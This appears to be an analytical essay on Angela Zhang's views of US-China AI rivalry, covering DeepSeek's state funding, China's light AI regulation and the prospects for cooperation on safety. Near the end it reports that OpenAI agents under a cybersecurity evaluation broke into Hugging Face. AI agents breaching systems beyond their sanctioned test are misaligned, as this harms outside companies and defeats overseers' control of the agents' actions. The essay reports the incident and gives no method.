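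The AI fund received less than 0.3 percent of the company, but it was exempt from the terms set for all the other investors, who had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. These details come from Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. A second, larger round followed in October, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* later confirmed many of the investors from company registration records.

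| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterward | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2 percent | about 27 percent |
| Contribution of the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied about 28 billion yuan of DeepSeek's second funding round. At that round's valuation, they together own a little under 5 percent of the company.

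Some of this supports Zhang's interpretation. A fund that wanted profit or control would have little use for a 0.3 percent stake, but even a small voting stake could help it follow DeepSeek's plans and press for changes. The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, which stand to gain if DeepSeek favors Chinese hardware, joined the second round. But DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested, so the investment did not cause that. The Information's sources also said that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, which suggests that DeepSeek still planned to use them. Zhang notes that very little public information is available about how the fund uses its vote.

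In early 2025, Zhang told Cognitive Revolution that DeepSeek was "quite independent" and that government allocation of resources led to corruption, inefficiency and losses. She said that "anything the Chinese government touches, it's not doing that well." By June 2026, she was warning Americans not to dismiss Chinese state investment as more of the same inefficiency.

The two positions are partly consistent. In 2025 she already thought that officials knew they were badly placed to create the technology but wanted to guide it in the national interest, and that DeepSeek would have to stay in close touch with them. In both years she credited private companies with the innovation. Her opinion of how well the state invests has changed. She attributes this to a recent pivot in China's strategy, but there is still little evidence of one. The AI fund's money came from the same line of semiconductor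 funds whose corruption and waste she had criticized, and its investment in DeepSeek has no visible results yet. Her newer view also depends on the state remaining a minor owner, as it still is. But the state's share of the money rose from 2 to 27 percent in a few months, and her older warning would apply if that continued.

### What counts as winning

Zhang has suggested that China may be content to be a "close second" in the AI race, according to the summary of LSE's podcast *The US-China AI race with Professor Angela Zhang* (2025). That would make sense if Beijing did not see having the best model as the main goal. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can operate on their own in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of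 progress to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy.

Yang and Zhang think the United States may well keep its lead if the prize is artificial general intelligence and whoever develops it first gains far more than everyone else. But if the value comes from cheap deployment, use in industry and learning across many companies, they think the United States could build the best models and still lose. Sinica's name for what China would then need is "artificial good-enough intelligence."

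The case for China assumes that it is good at diffusion. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whose work Labenz cited when introducing Zhang's interview, has argued that it isn't. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which make a country much more productive only when ordinary businesses in every sector adopt them. A country can lead in a few advanced industries and still be slow to spread these technologies. Most of Zhang's evidence comes from industries in which China is already a leading manufacturer, so it does not answer Ding. Her best counterexample is the drones that spray a third of China's farmland, because farming is an ordinary business. She does not say how many Chinese hospitals, offices and small factories use AI, or how much they gain from it, which would be a better test.

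In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Stanford researchers Guo and Xu (2026) treat overcapacity as part of a vicious cycle of weak demand, high unemployment and falling prices. They argue that high American wages give employers a strong reason to automate, while Chinese demand is too weak to sustain an industrial revolution. Their claim that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism is too strong, since imperial Germany was among the leaders of the second one. China also installs half the world's new industrial robots, which does not suggest weak demand for automation, though subsidies have helped.

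Guo and Xu are more persuasive about compute. They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15. Serving a model to millions of users takes many chips, so a shortage limits deployment as well as training. Zhang treats the race for chips and the race to deploy AI as separate, but China needs chips for both. Beijing is trying to ease the shortage with a national computing grid, and she says it recently announced $300 billion for linked data centers, which will also need chips. Guo and Xu also report that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models had 10 to 150 million monthly users each, so the United States had the larger data flywheel, at least in chatbots.

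Zhang concedes that overcapacity causes problems, and trade friction may be the one that most weakens her argument. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China can create value beyond the model layer only if it has access to global markets. If overcapacity leads other governments to impose tariffs or security bans on cheap Chinese cars and robots, Chinese companies will lose markets they need. China has some leverage to prevent this, because foreign makers of robots and cars depend on its magnets and batteries.

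In 2026, Chinese models appeared to be a close second to American ones. Zhang told The Innovator that they were a few months behind and that a new one, Kimi K3, seemed to have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap in reasoning is similar, at three to six months, though outsiders can compare only released models. For most work in factories and offices, a delay of a few months matters little, and a cheap open-weight model may be the better buy.

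A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the leader might then keep pulling away. A far stronger American model might write better driving software, design better robots and generate training data in simulation, which would make the data from China's cars and drones less useful. Zhang's case for deployment would therefore be strongest if progress in the best models slowed, but it had not slowed by late 2026.

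## Why does Zhang expect cooperation only after a disaster?

Zhang doubts that the American and Chinese governments will cooperate seriously on AI safety until an accident frightens them. "I think what the world needs is a disaster at the moment," she told Cognitive Revolution in early 2025, though she hoped it would be small enough to contain. Her pessimism draws on her work on both countries. She thinks that China's leaders learn of problems too late and that American presidents have had political reasons to confront China.

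### Why Beijing regulates AI lightly

China looked like a strict regulator of AI when Zhang wrote *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI before other countries did. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could shape public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Zhang wrote that no other country required such a license.

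She argues that these rules restrain the industry much less than they seem to. She borrows the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that law has *expressive power*, which means it can change behavior by conveying information and helping people coordinate, apart from any penalties. This matters a great deal in China, where officials and companies look for signs of what the leaders want. In her view, the 2023 measures on generative AI gave the public little protection but signaled to the industry that the state wanted it to grow. Courts sent a similar signal. When the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an AI-generated image in November 2023, the judge said this would encourage people to use AI.

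Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The state makes policy for the AI industry but also invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so strict rules would hurt the state's own interests. American chip controls gave the state another reason not to slow Chinese companies down. The economy had been weak since early 2023, and officials wanted to restore confidence. Harms such as job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened social or political stability.

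Political speech is the main exception. In 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, for circulating content the authorities considered inappropriate, and ByteDance blamed its algorithm. Zhang thinks the fear of losing control over public discussion has driven most of China's AI rules. The security assessment therefore focuses on a model's output. A chatbot could pass without anyone testing it for abilities such as deception or self-replication.

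The 2023 measures also exempt AI that companies use internally or sell to other businesses, so they don't cover most research and industrial use. Zhang cites Robin Li, Baidu's founder, who counted 238 large language models in China in January 2024, of which the government had approved only about 40. She takes this as a sign of how much escapes oversight. But the figures could also mean that approval was hard to get, and many of the unapproved models may never have been intended for the public.

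On April 10, 2026, five Chinese agencies issued new rules for AI services that simulate human companionship, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. The rules treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The authorities acted on this harm before it became a national crisis, earlier than Zhang's account would suggest. But the rules cover only a narrow group of consumer services and do little about the industrial uses and dangerous abilities that worried her.

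### How a danger could grow

Zhang fears an AI disaster in China because, in her pyramid model, problems reach the leaders late. The leaders can then act with great force, but by then the damage may be very hard to reverse. She sees this pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market.

Conditions in the AI industry could make the delay more dangerous. Zhang wrote in 2024 that fierce competition was leading Chinese companies to give safety a low priority. Ethics reviews relied mostly on universities and companies policing themselves. Some leading Chinese models, then about as capable as GPT-3.5, had not been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities. This evidence is dated because Chinese models have advanced greatly since then, but any remaining gap in testing would matter more now.

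Most of her examples are problems that built up over months or years. The model therefore fits slow harms, such as the spread of AI-assisted fraud, better than a sudden accident, which would be hard to hide from the leaders. It could still apply to the minor failures that often come before an accident, because a local official might prefer not to report them.

In 2024, Zhang described American regulation as light but not absent. President Biden had ordered developers of powerful models to disclose their safety test results, and AI companies faced many private lawsuits. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Zhang told Cognitive Revolution that the United States was following China's lead by relaxing its rules. This especially worried her because American companies were still ahead, so the most dangerous abilities would probably appear there first.

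### Why American policy hardened

In the same interview, Zhang previewed a paper she was writing, *America's Legal Gambit Against China*, on why relations had deteriorated so badly. The usual explanations focus on what she calls demand, the reasons Americans wanted a tougher policy, such as manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports and China's challenge to American dominance. Zhang wanted to add supply, the institutions that turn this demand into policy, most importantly the presidency.

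The US Constitution divides power over foreign affairs between the president and Congress. In *Trump vs. China, round two* (2024), a column published after Trump's reelection, Zhang argues that this power has become concentrated in the executive branch. Partisanship has grown, expertise in Congress has declined, and courts defer to presidents on national security. The meaning of national security has also expanded so much that the government cited national security to block Chinese investment in a dating app.

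Trump made full use of this discretion in his first term. He imposed tariffs on China under Section 301, a trade law that presidents had rarely used in this way, sanctioned the Chinese technology companies Huawei and ZTE, and tried to ban TikTok. His administration began the China Initiative, an anti-espionage program that investigated many ethnic Chinese scientists, some of whom moved to China. Zhang argues that Trump also increased the demand for such measures, for instance by calling the coronavirus the "China virus." Biden kept nearly all of Trump's measures and went further on export controls. She concludes that such measures last once a president has built the institutions to carry them out.

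This account explains why policy changed so quickly after 2017, but it may overstate Trump's influence on public opinion. Views of China also worsened around 2020 in Australia, Britain and Sweden, where his speeches are unlikely to have been the main cause. Biden may have continued Trump's policies because he inherited institutions that were hard to dismantle, or because he looked at China's conduct and reached similar conclusions.

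Zhang says that in trying to contain China, the United States has come to resemble it. In her view, power over China policy is concentrated in one office, and the policy is volatile. Trump, for example, first tried to ban TikTok and then became what she called its "biggest savior." She also considers the results fragile, since sanctions meant to weaken Huawei gave it more reason to become self-sufficient. In a January 2025 column, Zhang (2025) expected the resemblance to grow as Trump surrounded himself with loyalists. That September, a month after Nvidia agreed to give the government a share of its Chinese revenue, Milhaupt and Zhang (2025) criticized an executive branch that "makes up rules on the fly" and strikes opaque deals with favored companies.

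American courts can still stop a president in ways that Chinese courts cannot stop Xi. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Liu (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Tariff Decision Could Affect Trump’s China Negotiations*, writes that the decision narrows the president's power to act alone on trade. The ruling left other tariff laws in place, including Section 301.

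The claim that tough measures last is also weaker now that Washington is considering selling China chips such as the H200. PYMNTS, a business news site, calls the White House's new approach more transactional. Trump could loosen the controls about as easily as Biden tightened them. This supports Zhang's point about presidential discretion, but it also means a president who wanted to cooperate with China could begin quickly, without waiting for a disaster.

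### The case for needing a disaster

Zhang's argument about cooperation, as she gave it to Cognitive Revolution, runs roughly as follows:

1. Rival leaders will restrain a technology together if they understand that it could kill them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear agreements even though they were close to war.
2. Nobody understands AI well enough to know what it will be able to do. Zhang cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who says that researchers don't know how these systems work.
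3. Regulators therefore don't take the danger seriously, and they won't until an accident threatens social or political stability.

She concludes that the biggest obstacle to cooperation between the two countries "is not geopolitics" but the fact that no such disaster has happened.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports her view. Everyone understood what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima in 1945, yet an American plan for international control failed the next year because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries to the edge of war. This suggests that a scare can help, but leaders had understood the danger for 18 years without reaching an agreement, mainly because of geopolitics.

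The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was also unusually attractive to the two superpowers, because it kept the bomb from other countries while letting the superpowers keep theirs. A similar AI agreement would try to keep dangerous models from third parties. In 2024, Zhang urged the United States and China to prevent the proliferation of advanced AI. But anyone can copy an open-weight model after its release, whereas building a bomb takes scarce material and large factories.

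Her conclusion about geopolitics also conflicts with her other work. In the 2024 paper she called the chip embargo "a formidable obstacle to meaningful cooperation" and urged Washington to reconsider it. She argued that the controls pushed China toward self-sufficiency, which left the United States less able to judge the risks from Chinese AI. According to the notes to a podcast interview, Regulating AI's *Understanding the Role of Government and Big Tech in China’s AI Landscape*, she also said that the restrictions may make China less cooperative. The best way to reconcile these views is to treat the rivalry as a real obstacle that a big enough fright would overcome.

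Zhang's own account of American politics casts doubt on cooperation even after a disaster. If a president gains by blaming China, a disaster is another chance to do so. The pandemic killed millions of people and threatened both countries, yet Zhang recalls that Trump used it to blame China. A serious AI accident involving a Chinese model could easily have the same effect in Washington, and one involving an American model could have it in Beijing. A disaster seems most likely to produce cooperation if both governments believe it could have started in either country.

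Her account of China also suggests that an accident might not lead to cooperation. Chinese officials might conceal one that they had managed to contain, in which case it would not alarm other governments. If China's leaders did find out, they might respond with a domestic crackdown, as they did with Ant and Didi, rather than with diplomacy.

### A climate panel for AI

When Labenz asked what would be useful before a disaster, Zhang recommended an international body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Independent scientists from around the world would share what they knew about AI's abilities and report to their governments, so that the US and China would at least be working from the same facts.

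She compared the spending to insurance, and thought it would be worth spending a little to prepare even if the chance of AI getting out of control were only 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. The arithmetic supports her. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. A 0.01 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion. If a panel removed one-hundredth of that risk, it would be worth $100 million, probably more than it would cost to run for a year.

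Unlike insurance, however, which pays out after a loss, a scientific panel is useful only if governments act on its findings. The IPCC has given governments a clear account of climate change for decades, yet they have cut emissions slowly. That record is evidence against the idea that leaders act on dangers they understand. The insurance argument also justifies a cheap panel much more easily than an expensive measure. Zhang told Regulating AI that she favors developing AI more slowly, and a 0.01 percent risk would not obviously justify that.

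The United Nations has since created a body much like the one Zhang described. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual summary of existing research, but they do not tell governments what to do or cover military AI. Zhang's proposal was more ambitious because she wanted scientists to share intelligence about what AI can do. The leading companies' strongest models are unreleased, so a panel that relies on existing research will learn about them late.

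The two governments also disagree about the UN's role. The Trump administration told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI. A year later, China's foreign ministry said the UN should have a central part in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A scientific panel has no power to control AI, but this dispute could still make it harder for both governments to trust the same findings.

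By mid-2026, Zhang was arguing for "coopetition," in which rivals cooperate on some matters while competing on others. She and Yang raised it on Sinica while discussing the platform state. The idea is closer to her 2024 paper, which called for the two countries to seek common ground, than to her remark that the world needs a disaster.

### Talks without a disaster

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors, according to *Trump Wraps China Visit*, from the American think tank CFR. The protocol resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it restricts third parties more than the two powers. It is hard to see how the protocol would work while Chinese companies publish some of their best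 models for anyone to download.

The summit avoided the harder questions. A new Board of Trade seems to be for "non-sensitive goods," which would exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The AI governance center at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

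The United States and China also had reasons to talk besides fear of AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Zhang had warned in 2024 that the United States was losing sight of Chinese AI, and that lack of insight gives rivals a reason to meet even if neither expects a disaster.

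The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had reached consensus on subjects including tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment. On AI, it said only that they had held a dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that a new dialogue had begun. He may have meant the same channel.

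So the two governments began talking without the disaster that Zhang thought they needed. But they have not announced any limits on what either may build, so her thesis still holds if cooperation means restraint and not just talks. It also fits fairly well with an earlier agreement, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No AI disaster prompted that agreement, but it addressed a danger that leaders had understood for decades.

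In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was closer to the accident Zhang had in mind. She had told Cognitive Revolution that the world's leaders needed to be shown AI's dangerous capabilities, and the attack on a real company came close to doing that.

The break-in cannot explain the decision to hold talks, because the two governments had made it in May. The Chinese commerce and foreign ministries did not mention the break-in in their September statements about the dialogue. It was visible and contained, as Zhang had hoped a disaster would be, but it did not threaten social or political stability, so it is a weak test of her thesis. If leaders will act only after something much worse, there is less reason to expect it to stay contained.
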